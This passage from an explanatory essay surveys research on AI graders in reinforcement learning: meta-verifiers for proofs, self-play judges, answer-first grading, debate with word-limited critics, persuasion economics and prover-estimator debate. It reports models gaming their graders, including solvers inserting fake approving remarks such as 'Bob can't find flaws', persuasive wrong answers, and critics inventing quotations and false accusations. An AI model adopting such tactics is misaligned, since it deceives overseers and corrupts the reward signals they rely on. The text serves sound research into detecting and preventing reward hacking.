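Mathematicians first scored a set of proofs as 0 (fundamentally flawed), 0.5 (sound with minor gaps) or 1 (complete). The verifier learned to list a proof's problems and predict its score. Its reward depended only on the score, so it could earn the full reward by giving a flawed proof the right score and inventing the flaw. To prevent this, Shao and colleagues trained a *meta-verifier* to rate whether the listed problems were real and justified the score, and multiplied the verifier's reward by that rating. The meta-verifier's average quality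 rating for the verifier's analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and the verifier's scores were no less accurate.

The proof writer must also evaluate its own proof. If both parts have the required format, its reward is

R = 0.76 × s + 0.24 × (1 − |s′ − s|) × m,

where s is the verifier's score for the proof, s′ is the writer's own score and m is the rating of its self-evaluation. Suppose the verifier gives a proof 0. A writer that claims the proof is perfect gets nothing, while one that accurately explains the flaw gets 0.24. Boasting about a bad proof therefore has a cost. But if the proof fools the verifier, a writer that calls it perfect can earn the full reward of 1. The formula rewards honesty only about mistakes that the verifier can find.

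As the writer improves, its proofs become harder to check, and the verifier needs new labeled examples to train on. In the last two rounds, Shao and colleagues labeled these automatically. The verifier analyzes each proof many times. If enough of the analyses that give the lowest score pass meta-verification, the proof is labeled with that score. If no analysis finds a genuine problem, the proof is labeled 1. In spot checks, the automatic labels agreed well with experts' judgments.

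Automatic labels have a weakness that checkability training avoids. A flawed proof that fools every analysis enters the next round labeled "correct", and the verifier then learns to accept others like it. Checkability training uses an answer key, so a wrong solution that fools the verifier still enters the next round labeled "wrong".

With extensive computation, the resulting model solved five of the six problems at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam competition for undergraduates, according to the mathematicians who assessed its best proofs for the team. Its proofs for the fully solved problems passed all 64 verification attempts. These results show that the grader was good enough to guide the model to correct proofs. They don't show whether training made the proofs easier for people to check, because nobody compared how accurately people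 judged proofs written before and after training.

One way to make a grader stricter is to run it several times and accept an answer only if every run accepts it. *AdvancedMathBench* (2026) describes a verifier that accepts a proof only if eight separate passes all accept it. If each pass has a 30 per cent chance of spotting a flaw and the passes are independent, a flawed proof gets through about 6 per cent of the time. But a correct proof with a 95 per cent chance of being accepted on each pass gets through all eight only 66 per cent of the time. The passes are not independent when a flaw is persuasive, because wording that misleads the verifier once is likely to mislead it again.

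A grader can also stay fixed during training if its instructions are detailed enough. In *QED-Nano*, Qu, Setlur and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to write proofs, using a fixed 20-billion-parameter model as the judge. Each problem came with its own marking scheme, written by a stronger model, which listed the steps that earn points and common mistakes that earn none. Like a sneaky prover, the lists of mistakes show the judge tempting wrong arguments, but they don't change when the proof writer finds a new one. The proof writer's scores on two proof benchmarks rose along with its training reward, so if the model exploited the judge, that didn't prevent real progress.

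*RLAC* (2025) makes the adversary a critic, which reads each answer and names one requirement the answer is likely to fail. A separate validator decides whether it does, and that result is used to train both the writer and the critic. For the worked answer of 54, a good critic would name the requirement that the price per pen match the question, and the validator would need to check only that. This helps when an answer contains too many claims to check, because the validator no longer has to choose among them at random. But if the validator accepts a false claim that the critic correctly flagged, the writer is rewarded and the critic learns to flag other claims instead.

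## Grading rules that shut out rhetoric, and their cost in clarity

A developer can reduce the effect of persuasive wording on a grader by changing how the grader reaches a verdict. Unlike retraining, this doesn't require a supply of marked answers. One rule makes the grader write down its own answer before it uses the candidate's. Another limits how many words a critic may use to attack an answer. In maths experiments, both rules kept graders from getting steadily worse during training, but each also excludes some of the explanation that makes a correct answer easy to check.

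### A hidden check on the judge

In *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, Zhou (2026) examined what happens when a model trains on its own verdicts. Qwen3-4B, a small open model, wrote four answers to each of 128 grade-school maths questions and judged them without an answer key. Training then made the accepted answers more likely and the rejected ones less likely. Zhou calls this self-play and ran it for two rounds in most of the experiments.

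Zhou checked the verdicts by comparing each final answer with the known result. The known results never appeared in a prompt and did not influence training.

On 1,319 test questions, the judge's acceptance rate rose from 72 to 94 per cent, while the share of correct answers stayed at about 20 per cent. In the run for which Zhou gives the most detail, the judge accepted about 96 per cent of correct answers both before and after training, but its acceptance of wrong ones rose from 65 to 91 per cent, so almost all of the extra approvals went to wrong answers. By those rates, d′ fell from 1.4 to 0.5.

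The model's wrong answers became more persuasive during training, so the judge had not simply become more lenient. Zhou had the original, untrained version grade answers to a subset of 128 questions, and it accepted 65 per cent of the earlier wrong answers and 89 per cent of the later ones. The later wrong answers it accepted had a clean structure and bad arithmetic. They were also shorter on average, so padding doesn't explain their success. Other models also accepted more of the later wrong answers. Gemma 3 12B, from a different developer, accepted 76 per cent of the earlier ones and 92 per cent of the later ones.

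Zhou then repeated the training with exact match as the reward, to test whether the judge's verdicts were responsible. Accuracy rose by 3 percentage points, and the gap between approval and accuracy changed by less than 1 point. When the reward was the judge's verdicts, approval rose by 14 points and accuracy stayed flat.

### Answering before judging

A judge told to solve the problem itself and to reject the answer if unsure still accepted 72 per cent of wrong answers. A similar instruction had little effect on the image-reading judges described earlier. Zhou's stricter rule required the judge to write "My answer:" and a result before comparing answers. The judge could still see the candidate's answer, but that answer counted as accepted only if it matched the judge's.

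| What the judge does | Wrong answers accepted after self-play (%) | Test questions |
|---|---|---|
| Scores the candidate's answer | 90.6 | 1,319 |
| Scores it after an instruction to work out the answer | 71.9 | 128 |
| Writes its own answer first, then compares | 1.2 | 128 |
| Solves the problem without seeing the candidate's answer | 1.0 | 1,319 |

On the smaller set of questions, 1.2 per cent is about one wrong answer. The judge that solved the problems without seeing the candidate's answers also accepted 97 per cent of the correct ones, so it rarely accepted a wrong answer or rejected a correct one.

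The low rates follow from a simple bound. A judge that accepts only exact matches can accept a wrong answer only by producing the same wrong answer itself. Let s be its accuracy, when it works independently, on the problems that the policy got wrong. Then

FPR ≤ 1 − s.

Zhou measured the judge's accuracy at 93 per cent, which limits its false-positive rate to 7 per cent. The actual rate was lower because two solvers who are both wrong often give different answers. The limit doesn't depend on how the candidate's answer is worded, so rhetoric can't push the rate above it, provided the judge actually works independently.

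Zhou also uses the bound to test for *anchoring*, the influence of the candidate's answer on the judge's own. The judge that was only told to work out the answer accepted 72 per cent of wrong answers, far above the bound of 7 per cent, and Zhou concludes that the candidate's answer had swayed it. This assumes that the judge followed the instruction, but it may have skipped the calculation because Zhou capped its replies at 256 tokens. The strict rule also replaced the judge's score with a mechanical comparison. In a later test with a different policy, the judge that solved problems first had 2,048 tokens and was allowed to reason. The order of the steps may therefore be only one of several causes of the drop from 72 to 1.2 per cent.

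Zhou also trained the policy in three runs with the independent judge's verdicts as the reward, and the judge accepted none of roughly 380 wrong answers. The policy's accuracy stayed about the same, so the rule prevented reward hacking without making the policy better at maths.

### A strong judge and a handicapped policy

In the main experiments, Zhou made the policy answer in a short fixed format, with its usual reasoning switched off, to keep accuracy low on easy questions. The same model solved 93 per cent of the problems when it acted as the judge. The judge was therefore much more capable than the policy it graded, but developers most need help when the policy is more capable than the judge.

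When the policy could reason, it started at 84 per cent accuracy on a related set of maths questions, and after self-play approval exceeded accuracy by only 9 points. The gap couldn't have been much larger, because approval can exceed accuracy by no more than the share of wrong answers. The judge still accepted 54 per cent of those wrong answers. On TruthfulQA, a set of factual questions where the policy started at 89 per cent, the judge slightly underestimated its accuracy.

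Self-play doesn't always lead to hacking either. Zhou ran it five times with Gemma 3 12B as both policy and judge. In three runs approval rose by 16 to 21 points with no change in accuracy, and in the other two approval didn't rise. The study has a single author, and its main results come from small models on one type of problem, so an independent replication would be valuable.

### Right answers that the grader can't find

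Suppose the task is to find the prime factors of 8,051, and the answer given is 83 × 97. A grader with a pencil can multiply these in less than a minute, but finding the factors from scratch would take much longer. Interactive proofs depend on this difference between checking and solving. A grader that must commit to its own answer first loses this advantage. If it can't find the factors, it has to reject a correct answer that it could easily have confirmed.

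Suppose a grader can solve 30 per cent of problems alone, including 30 per cent of those the policy got right. When the policy is right, the two answers match only if the grader is right too, so the true-positive rate is 30 per cent whether the policy gives a bare number or a perfectly clear derivation.

The rate would be higher if the grader and the policy succeeded on the same easy problems. In the earlier example, 60 of the 100 answers were correct. If those 60 included answers to all 30 problems the grader can solve, the grader would accept half of the correct answers, which is the most it could accept.

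The next table applies the rule to the original answers and two of the rewrites from the section on measurement. It assumes that the grader solves 30 per cent of the problems and makes the same mistake as the policy on 5 per cent of the wrong answers.

| Answers and rule | Correct accepted (%) | Wrong accepted (%) | d′ | Grader accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original, ordinary grading | 70 | 30 | 1.05 | 70 |
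| Rewrite A (more legible), ordinary grading | 85 | 15 | 2.07 | 85 |
| Rewrite B (more persuasive), ordinary grading | 85 | 50 | 1.04 | 67.5 |
| Any of these, grader answers first | 30 | 5 | 1.12 | 62.5 |

The rule makes both the persuasive and the legible rewrite useless. It slightly improves discrimination and makes the grader much stricter for a developer whose policy writes like rewrite B, but it cuts the grader's d′ by nearly half for a developer whose policy writes like rewrite A.

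Training would change in the same way. In the pen example, a grader that can work out the price of 18 pens would now accept 24 and reject 54, with or without working. This is a clear improvement on the grader that rejected the bare 24. But the worked 24 gets no more reward than the bare one, so the reward doesn't encourage the policy to show its working. Kirchner and colleagues similarly rewarded correct answers however they were written, and their policy's solutions became very hard to follow.

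A weak grader also allows a lot of reward hacking without rhetoric. If the grader solves only 30 per cent of the problems that the policy gets wrong, the bound allows a false-positive rate of up to 70 per cent. A policy could approach that limit by learning to repeat the grader's mistakes, such as its wrong answer about Australia's capital in the earlier example. Mistakes that vary from one attempt to the next would be harder to imitate.

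Zhou found signs of this weakness in programming. A small model wrote 16 programs for each of 120 problems, and Zhou kept one per problem based on a judge's verdicts. Because two correct programs rarely have the same text, the judge committed to a sketch of its own solution before scoring the candidates. Zhou measured the gap between the share of chosen programs that the judge accepted and the share that passed hidden tests. For a judge with 8 billion parameters, committing first cut the gap from 38 to 23 points. For one with 1.7 billion, which usually got its own solution wrong, the gap grew from 59 to 64 points, and to 66 when Zhou required a complete program instead of a sketch. A judge that commits to a wrong solution may well prefer programs that make the same mistake.

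Many tasks have no single correct answer to match. For example, two good summaries of the same medical record can differ in every sentence. Zhou suggests that graders could commit to a rubric or a set of tests for such tasks, but leaves this to future work. A rubric written in advance would stop a persuasive answer from changing the criteria, but the answer's wording could still influence the grader's decision about whether it met them.

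The rule could be relaxed to let the grader learn from the candidate's answer before committing to its own. A grader who reads "83 × 97" and checks the product could then adopt it, and legible working would be useful again. But a grader who reads the worked 54 and checks only the multiplication could also adopt 54. The strict rule protects the grader from false explanations by preventing it from using anything from the candidate, including true explanations.

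### Debate with short critiques

A word limit is less drastic, because the judge still reads the arguments. In the debate-training study mentioned at the start, Kenton and colleagues had one model write a solution to a competition-style maths problem as the *solver*, then argue against that solution as the *critic*. The judge was a weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which was not trained during the study. It read both texts and decided whether the solver's final answer was correct.

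The solver and the critic split the reward according to the judge's eight verdicts. If six favoured the solver, the solver received 0.75 and the critic 0.25. The critic therefore gained whenever the judge rejected a solution, even a correct one. Both roles could reason privately at any length. Critiques, but not solutions, were limited to 50, 100 or 150 words, depending on the run, and the critic lost reward in proportion to any excess. After training, a developer would use only the solver's first answer and discard the critic.

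The judge got 67 per cent of the problems right when it attempted them itself. The policy began slightly below that level but soon passed it, so for most of the training a weaker model was supervising a stronger one. This resembles the situation in which developers need graders more closely than Zhou's experiment does.

Kenton and colleagues tracked the judge's reliability with the *Matthews correlation coefficient* (MCC), which combines the four cells of the table of verdicts. TP and FP are the numbers of correct and wrong answers accepted, and TN and FN are the numbers of wrong and correct answers rejected:

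MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)).

A perfect judge has an MCC of 1, and one whose verdicts are unrelated to correctness has an MCC of 0. The grader in the earlier example of 100 answers accepted 48 correct and 12 wrong ones, which gives an MCC of 0.5. If it accepted ten more wrong answers, its MCC would fall to 0.27.

| Source of the reward | Peak accuracy on new problems (%) | Training runs |
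|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6 | 3 |
| Judge with a critic | 74.7 | 4 |
| Known correct answers | 77.3 | 1 |

Debate raised peak accuracy by about 2 points, or 45 per cent of the difference between training on the judge alone and training on known answers. Kenton and colleagues calculate a 99.87 per cent probability that debate reaches the higher peak. They acknowledge that this figure is overconfident because they treated several answers to the same question as independent.

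After the peak, the judge's MCC and the policy's accuracy both fell steadily when the judge worked alone. With a critic, the MCC stayed stable for much longer and accuracy remained close to its peak. This stability matters more than 2 extra points at the peak, because a developer without an answer key can't see when accuracy peaks and so doesn't know when to stop.

### What the solver and the critic wrote

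Without a critic, the solver learned to fill its solutions with approving comments that seemed to come from the judge or a critic. About 90 per cent of solutions contained such comments 30 per cent of the way through training, and almost all did by 60 per cent. The judge's replies meanwhile shrank from 3,000 words to 500.

In one example problem, a boss adds nine letters to the top of a pile during the day, and a secretary types whichever letter is on top. The task is to count the possible typing orders for the afternoon, given that letter 8 has been typed by lunchtime. The solver wrongly assumed that letter 9 would arrive before the secretary typed anything else, and answered 128. Its solution included the remarks "Bob can't find flaws" (Bob is the critic) and "Correct, logical, consumable. Success." The judge restated the false assumption in its own words and accepted the solution. The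 solution combines features of the boastful 54 and the worked 54, adding self-praise to an argument whose steps looked sound.

That kind of commentary disappeared when a real critic could reply. In one debate, the solver had to find the smallest value of an expression and assumed a certain sum could reach its lower bound. The critic pointed out in fewer than 100 words that, at this bound, an equation that must have three positive solutions has only one real solution. The judge confirmed the objection by working through the algebra and rejected the answer. A critique like this makes a solution more legible because the judge knows where to look.

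Other critiques relied more on rhetoric. In preliminary runs with no word limit, the critic wrote much longer replies and soon won on almost every problem. Kenton and colleagues attribute this to the judge's bias in favour of long text. In the blog post about the study, they add that accuracy collapsed in these runs. With a 150-word limit, the critic used bold type and emphatic language and sometimes dominated the debate, but the solver's accuracy held steady.

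The critic used its most extreme tactics against a weakened, easily swayed judge that could not reason before its verdict and had to reply in fewer than fifty words. Besides bold type, the critic used capital letters, invented quotations from the solution and falsely claimed that the solver had misread the question.

The critic was normally instructed to be an "Honest Broker" and confirm correct solutions, but its reward gave it no incentive to do so. It often conceded early in training but rarely did by the end. It ended up behaving the same way when it was instructed to give only the strongest case against the solution. The word limit restricted how much rhetoric the critic could use but didn't change its incentive to use it.

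Kenton and colleagues are willing to tolerate some of this, because only the solver's first answer matters after training. They compare the critic to a defence lawyer, who argues as strongly as possible whatever the facts. But they also call many of the critic's attempts silly and a form of judge hacking.

### When an objection needs more room

Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that the limits have a drawback. A critic with 150 words may be unable to explain a subtle error in enough detail, and the judge may then accept a flawed solution that a longer critique would have exposed.

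Short length limits can favour a dishonest critic. A critic can say "This proof is incomplete" about any proof, but showing exactly where a proof fails may take a page. A limit too short for that explanation still leaves room for the empty claim. Without a limit, the critic can raise dozens of objections that the judge has no time to check. The most useful limit lies between these extremes and probably depends on how complicated the errors are.

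The study found no sign of this loss of clarity at the limits it tested, as runs with limits of 50, 100 and 150 words developed similarly and reached similar peaks. That may be because a wrong solution to a competition problem often fails at one false step, which a critic can identify in a few sentences. A flaw in a long piece of software or a medical review may involve several facts, and nobody has tested these limits on such tasks.

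Results with the weakened judge suggest that extra text can help. Kenton and colleagues let the solver reply to the critique, under the same kind of word limit. The judge stayed reliable for longer than with the critique alone, and the policy's accuracy almost matched that of debates with the normal judge and no reply. The solver's replies also contained capitals and accusations, yet the judge focused more on the mathematics than before. With the normal judge, replies did not help.

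Restricting the solution itself worked badly. In a separate experiment without a critic, the solver had to write numbered steps, each under a character limit, so that the judge could check one small piece at a time. Accuracy peaked lower than in ordinary training and later fell faster. Kenton and colleagues suspect that following the format took effort away from the mathematics.

They also had the judge pick the better of two solutions. A forced choice rules out leniency, but the policy hacked the judge faster than before because the judge's choices depended on features unrelated to correctness.

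None of these experiments tested how well people could judge the solutions. The solver was told to make its reasoning "exceptionally legible", and the judge remained reliable, as measured by MCC, when it had a critique to read. A user would receive the solution without the critique. Debate training may have made the solutions easier to check, but accuracy and the judge's MCC can't show whether it did.

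### Harsh critiques of correct answers

A similar experiment had a less encouraging result. In *Research update: RL on debate games shows proposal accuracy uplift alongside judge hacking*, Wells, Velja and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-30B to propose and criticize solutions to competition maths problems, with the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B as the judge. In the longer version of the debate, the critic spoke before and after the proposer's reply.

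The critic learned to condemn every solution in strong, emotional language. In the longer debates, it often began by saying that the solution appeared correct, then declared it "INCORRECT" in its final turn, when the proposer could no longer answer. After the first 50 training steps, the judge's agreement with the truth fell sharply, mainly because it rejected more and more correct solutions. A stronger judge's agreement also fell, but more slowly and by less.

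Here persuasion lowered the true-positive rate, because the persuasive text argued for rejection, whereas in most of the studies so far it raised the false-positive rate. The proposer still became more accurate, and with the weak judge it did better than a proposer trained without a critic. Even a judge that rejects most correct solutions can guide a policy if it rejects wrong ones more often. However, the policy learns nothing from a problem when the judge rejects every solution to it.

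Wells and colleagues blame the fact that the critic in their debates gains only from rejection and has the last word. But Kenton and colleagues found a stable judge in single-critique debates with both of these features, so they can't be the whole explanation. The word limit is a plausible reason for the difference, since the Google DeepMind critic also took over when it had no limit. Other differences could also explain it. Kenton and colleagues point out that they used harder problems and more capable models, and that the Qwen model could already solve most of its problems before training. The results from Wells and colleagues also come from a single random seed. Nobody has run the direct test, which would be to try both setups with and without the limit.

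Wells and colleagues propose two changes that wouldn't shorten an honest explanation. Both sides could make their final statements at the same time, so that neither has the last word. Or the critic could receive a large penalty when the proposer shows that an objection is baseless. Someone would then have to decide which objections are baseless, and a judge that is easily swayed by a critique may be just as easily swayed by the proposer's complaint about it.

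Two smaller studies bear on where a word limit would do the most harm. In *Debate with self-play best-of-n optimization*, Gould, Martin and colleagues (2026) selected the solutions that did best with a judge from up to 20 proposed for each of ten programming problems. With no critic, stronger selection convinced the judge more often but made the solutions less accurate. Adding a critique removed this effect, and adding a reply raised accuracy further. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) found that replies made no difference to verdicts on code and logic problems. Most of the benefit came from the critic's opening statement, and debate helped only when the critic was better than the unaided judge at telling right answers from wrong ones. If these results hold more widely, developers can cut later turns with little loss, but a tight limit on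 the opening critique could remove most of what the judge gains from debate.

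## Whether the two can be told apart in principle

Word limits, retrained verifiers and graders that answer first all help in some settings, but each has gaps or costs. A sceptic might say this is no accident, because no grader can ever tell legibility from persuasion. That claim runs three questions together:

- Is there a fact about whether a feature makes answers more legible or only more persuasive?
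- Can an observer who knows some of the right answers find out which it is?
- Can the grader tell from the answer alone?

When questions have right answers, there is a fact that distinguishes legibility from persuasion, whether or not anybody knows it. The swap test compares two changes, ΔT for right answers and ΔF for wrong ones. For a given grader, time limit, set of answers and way of adding the feature, both changes have definite values, even if another grader would give different ones.

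An observer with an answer key can estimate both changes, given enough verdicts. Suppose a grader judges 100 right and 100 wrong answers without the feature and another 100 of each with it, and accepts about half of every group. Each acceptance rate then has a standard error of 5 points and ΔT − ΔF has a standard error of 10, so the 95 per cent interval for ΔT − ΔF extends about 20 points either way. Narrowing it to 5 points either way takes about 1,500 verdicts per group. The observer must also assume that the questions with known answers resemble the others. These difficulties are practical and don't support the sceptic, whose argument is about the grader rather than the observer.

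### The sceptical argument

The sceptic's argument has three premises.

1. The grader sees only the question and the answer.
2. Any feature that makes a grader accept right answers more often can also appear in some wrong answer.
3. Optimization will find that wrong answer.

The sceptic concludes that the grader cannot tell whether a feature is evidence or bait.

The second premise is too weak for this conclusion. If only one wrong answer in a thousand could have the feature, the feature would still be good evidence. The sceptic needs the stronger premise that nearly every question the policy can't solve has a wrong answer as appealing as a right one. Economists have studied when this holds in models where one person tries to persuade another, and the result depends mostly on what the listener can check.

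### When claims cost nothing

In *Strategic Information Transmission*, Crawford and Sobel (1982) analysed a sender who knows something that a receiver needs to know. Economists call the sender's message *cheap talk* when the sender can say anything at no cost and the receiver can't verify it.

The sceptic is right about cheap talk from a sender who always wants its answer accepted. In *Lecture 4* of an MIT course, Wolitzky (2024) notes that no equilibrium of such a game conveys any information. Any claim that persuaded the grader would soon appear in wrong answers too. A grader with no other evidence can rely only on the policy's overall accuracy. If 60 of 100 answers are right, it does best to accept all of them, including the 40 wrong ones.

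Some information can get through if the grader's and the policy's interests partly agree. Let an answer's quality be a number between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. The best score for the grader equals the quality, the best score for the policy is 0.1 higher, and each loses the square of the distance from its best score. The policy would inflate an exact report of quality, but a vague report can work. If the policy reports only whether the quality is below or above 0.3, the grader gives the midpoint of the reported range, which is 0.15 or 0.65. When the quality is 0.3, the policy's best score is 0.4, which is 0.25 away from both, so it gains nothing by lying. Below 0.3 the lower score is better for the policy, and above 0.3 the higher one is.

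In general the cut-off is 1/2 − 2b, where b is the policy's bias. If the bias is 0.25 or more, there is no cut-off and every message is uninformative. A policy trained on approval is optimized for the highest score it can get, whatever the quality, so its bias is well above 0.25.

Even so, a sender who always wants a yes can sometimes be informative about which of two things is better. Wolitzky gives the example of a seller with two goods and a buyer who will take at most one. Each good's value to the buyer is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, and so is the value of buying nothing. The seller earns the same from either good, so has no reason to lie about which is better. If the seller says nothing, the buyer buys half the time. If the seller names the better good, the buyer expects a value of 2/3 and buys two-thirds of the time, and both gain.

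A developer could use this by asking a policy which of its two answers is better and giving it the same reward whichever one the grader picks. The arrangement is fragile because, as Wolitzky points out, a sender's small private preference for one outcome might determine what it says, and the policy's ranking would then be worthless.

### When evidence can't be faked

The opposite extreme is a writer who can withhold evidence but can't forge it. Grossman (1981) and Milgrom's *Good News and Bad News* (1981) began this line of work. In Milgrom's model, buyers assume that any product information a salesman withholds is unfavourable.

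In a small example, a program can pass zero, one, two or three official tests, with each total equally likely. The policy can attach the test report or leave it out, but it can't alter it. If the policy never attached a report, the grader would expect an average of 1.5 passes. The policy therefore gains by attaching reports for programs with two or three passes, which lowers the average for the rest to 0.5. It then gains by attaching reports for programs with one pass as well. In the end, a missing report means zero passes, so the grader knows the quality of every program.

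Economists call this process unravelling. According to *Hotelling Lectures* (2023), it happens even when each sender can only prove its exact type or stay silent, as long as the best type strictly prefers proof to being mistaken for a worse one.

Unravelling can stop if the grader doesn't know whether the writer has any evidence to show, because the grader then can't tell a hidden bad report from a missing one. Suppose 400 of 800 programs were never tested, and the other 400 have reports, 100 for each possible total from zero to three passes. If programs with zero or one pass hide their reports, the silent group contains 600 programs. Assuming the untested programs would perform like the tested ones, the group would have 700 passes, an average of 1.17. A policy with one pass therefore does better by hiding its report, and a policy with two does better by showing it.

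The selected quotations in the earlier drug example work the same way. A reader who knows the writer read all eight trials can infer from three favourable quotations that the other five trials were probably unfavourable, but someone who doesn't know the number of trials can infer very little.

When evidence is unforgeable, the sceptic's second premise is false, because a wrong answer can't have the feature. But a language model can type "passed three of three tests" under any program. That line counts as evidence only if the grader can confirm where it came from, so unforgeable evidence depends on a check outside the text. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* places cheap talk and verifiable disclosure at the two ends of a continuum. Most answers a grader reads fall between them, with some claims the grader can check and many it can't.

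### When the grader can check only part

In *On Optimal Rules of Persuasion*, Glazer and Rubinstein (2004) studied a listener in this middle position. A speaker wants the listener to accept a request. Whether the listener should accept depends on two facts, but the listener has time to check only one. Their examples include an employer who can interview just one of an applicant's two former bosses.

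For a grader, the two facts might be the quality of an answer's data and the quality of its reasoning, each equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. The answer deserves acceptance if the two values add up to at least 1. The writer knows both values and always wants the answer accepted. The table compares three rules, with acceptance rates calculated from the areas in Glazer and Rubinstein's example.

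| Rule | Deserving answers accepted | Undeserving answers accepted | All verdicts mistaken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore the writer and accept if the data score at least 1/2 | 75% | 25% | 1/4 |
| Let the writer claim both values, then check one at random | 100% | 50% | 1/4 |
| Let the writer choose which part to show, and accept if it scores at least 2/3 | 89% | 22% | 1/6 |

Glazer and Rubinstein prove that no rule makes fewer mistakes than the last one. That rule makes fewer errors of both kinds than the first rule, so letting an interested party talk makes this grader more accurate. The grader can't treat the writer's words as evidence, but it can use them to decide what to check.

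The best rule still fails one time in six, for a reason that resembles the sceptic's second premise. Suppose one answer has good data and good reasoning and should be accepted. Two others should be rejected, because one has good data but bad reasoning and the other has good reasoning but bad data. The writers of the bad answers can say whatever the writer of the good one would say. So if the grader accepts the good answer after checking only its data, it will also accept the answer with good data and bad reasoning. Glazer and Rubinstein show that, under any rule, the chances of a mistake on the three answers add up to at least 1.

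The same reasoning applies to longer answers. Suppose a correct answer makes 20 claims, and each of 20 wrong answers gets a different one of those claims wrong. A grader that can check only three claims and knows nothing else about the subject will accept the wrong answers, on average, at least 85 per cent as often as the correct one. Random checks had the same failure rate in the earlier example of 20 claims, and no other way of choosing the three can lower it.

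This grader accepts 89 per cent of deserving answers and 22 per cent of undeserving ones, so it tells them apart fairly well. The sceptic is still partly right, because some undeserving answers pass and a policy could learn to write more of them.

### Errors that nobody can find

The strongest support for the second premise comes from research on debate. *Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) reported on debates between people in front of human judges. It found that a dishonest debater can often construct an argument containing a fatal error that is very hard to locate. Researchers now call this the *obfuscated arguments problem*, and Barnes and Christiano had no fix for it.

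A complete argument may be too long to present. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains that a computation can be short in the form an AI system uses but far too long to write out in steps that a person could judge. Researchers therefore have one debater split the argument into parts and the other choose a part to challenge. The debaters repeat this until they reach a claim small enough for a person to check.

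In the standard illustration, a debater claims that 8,051 is prime. If it weren't, it would have a factor between 2 and 89, so the debater splits that range into nine smaller ranges (2 to 9, 10 to 19 and so on up to 80 to 89) and claims that each contains no factor. The claim about the last range is false, because 83 × 97 = 8,051. An opponent who doesn't know the factors has a one in nine chance of challenging the right range.

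Anyone can search nine short ranges for a factor. Nobody knows a fast way to find the factors of a number with hundreds of digits, but the Miller–Rabin test can quickly show that they exist. Both debaters may then know that the argument contains an error without being able to find it.

An honest debater could use the same argument for 8,053, which is prime. The nine claims would have the same wording and structure, and eight of them would be true in both the false argument and the sound one. This is very close to what the sceptic needs. Here a judge could ignore the argument and run the Miller–Rabin test, but most long arguments have no such shortcut.

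One solution is to forbid splitting and require the debater to write out the whole argument in steps that a person can judge, so that an opponent can point to any step. For a large piece of software, this would mean documenting how and why every part of the code works.

### Betting on where the flaw is

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, propose another solution, in which the opponent never has to find the error. They call the prover Alice and the estimator Bob. Bob first estimates the probability that the original claim is true, and each round then has four steps.

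1. Alice says whether Bob's existing estimate for the current claim is too high, too low or about right.
2. Alice splits the current claim into a few smaller ones.
3. Bob gives the probability that each smaller claim is true. Alice gains if these new probabilities bear out what she said in step 1, in proportion to the difference, and loses if they contradict her.
4. Alice picks one of the smaller claims, and the next round is about that claim.

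In the last round, a person's judgement replaces Bob's new estimates. The stakes rise each round, so an honest Alice who loses points to a dishonest Bob early on can recover them when the debate reaches something a person can check.

For the false claim about 8,051, Bob can say that exactly one of the nine ranges contains a factor and that each is equally likely to contain it. Alice has to find a range where he is badly wrong. If she can't locate the factor either, she will probably pick a range that has none, where Bob's estimate was off by only 1/9. If she splits that range into nine and still can't find anything, the next error is at most 1/81, so her obfuscation gains her almost nothing.

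Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove completeness and soundness for this protocol. Let d be the number of levels of splitting and ρ a measure, explained below, of how delicate the argument is. An honest Alice can secure an average payoff of at least 1/ρ^(d+1) on nearly all questions. Against any fixed Alice there is a Bob who limits her average payoff to

(share of her answers that are right) / ρ^(d+1) + η,

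where η is a margin that Bob can shrink by computing more.

If Bob plays well, a developer can estimate Alice's accuracy from her payoff without an answer key. With ρ = 4 and d = 2, the threshold is 1/64, or about 0.0156. If η is 0.001 and Alice's average payoff is 0.015, at least 89 per cent of her answers must be right.

The result assumes that Alice can answer every smaller question that could come up and that the person judges the last one correctly. The proof shows that a suitable Bob exists, but not that training will produce him. He may also have to do a lot of work. The upper limit on that work grows with 1/η², which is a million in this example, and with 2^(3q), where q is the number of claims in each split. The second factor is 512 for three claims and about 134 million for nine, though a real Bob might need to do much less work than the limit allows.

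The most restrictive assumption is *stability*. An argument is ρ-stable if its conclusion has at most a ρ × ε chance of being wrong whenever each smaller claim has at most an ε chance of being wrong. Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of a drug that two-thirds of studies support. Most studies still support the drug unless a quarter of the favourable ones turn out to be flawed, so ρ is 4 however many studies there are. An earlier version of the paper defined stability incorrectly, which made the main theorem wrong, and three of the current authors found and repaired the error.

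The argument about 8,053 is much more delicate. It fails if any one of its nine claims fails, so ρ is 9, the highest possible value for nine claims. The protocol then loses its advantage over writing everything out, and if ρ has been set lower, a prover can lose with this argument even though the number is prime. Brown-Cohen and colleagues accept this because the protocol cannot distinguish true from false arguments of this kind, and they prefer to reject both. They consider it reasonable to distrust an argument that depends on the exact combination of many imprecise judgements.

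The sceptic is partly right here. The protocol stops provers from gaining by obfuscation, but when arguments are delicate it does this by giving up correct answers. An honest prover can avoid this only by finding a sturdier argument for the same conclusion, and some true claims may not have one. Long mathematical proofs, which a single false step invalidates, look like the worst case, although formal proof software can check many of them in full.

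### What the grader can check for itself

Strictly speaking, no grader has only the question and the answer to go on. Any grader that can multiply, for example, can check "6 × 4 = 24" in a way the writer can't influence. The question and answer to a maths problem together determine whether the answer is right, so a grader with unlimited time could always tell. A grader that can't tell has all the information it needs and lacks only time or skill.

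Questions about the world are different. The text of an answer about a drug doesn't determine whether the drug works, and a grader who knows nothing about the trials can't find out by thinking harder. The first premise is a real limit here unless the grader can look outside the text.

A judge can settle much of a dispute by checking one outside fact, if the argument leads to it. Brown-Cohen and colleagues imagine a debate over a large set of changes to a program. A critic claims that one function returns a wrong value, the author traces through the code to defend it, and they end up disagreeing about how a library behaves. The author cites the documentation, and the critic replies that the system runs a different version of the library. The judge can look up the version without having read the program. When grading rules make the judge answer first, the judge's own solution also serves as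 outside information.

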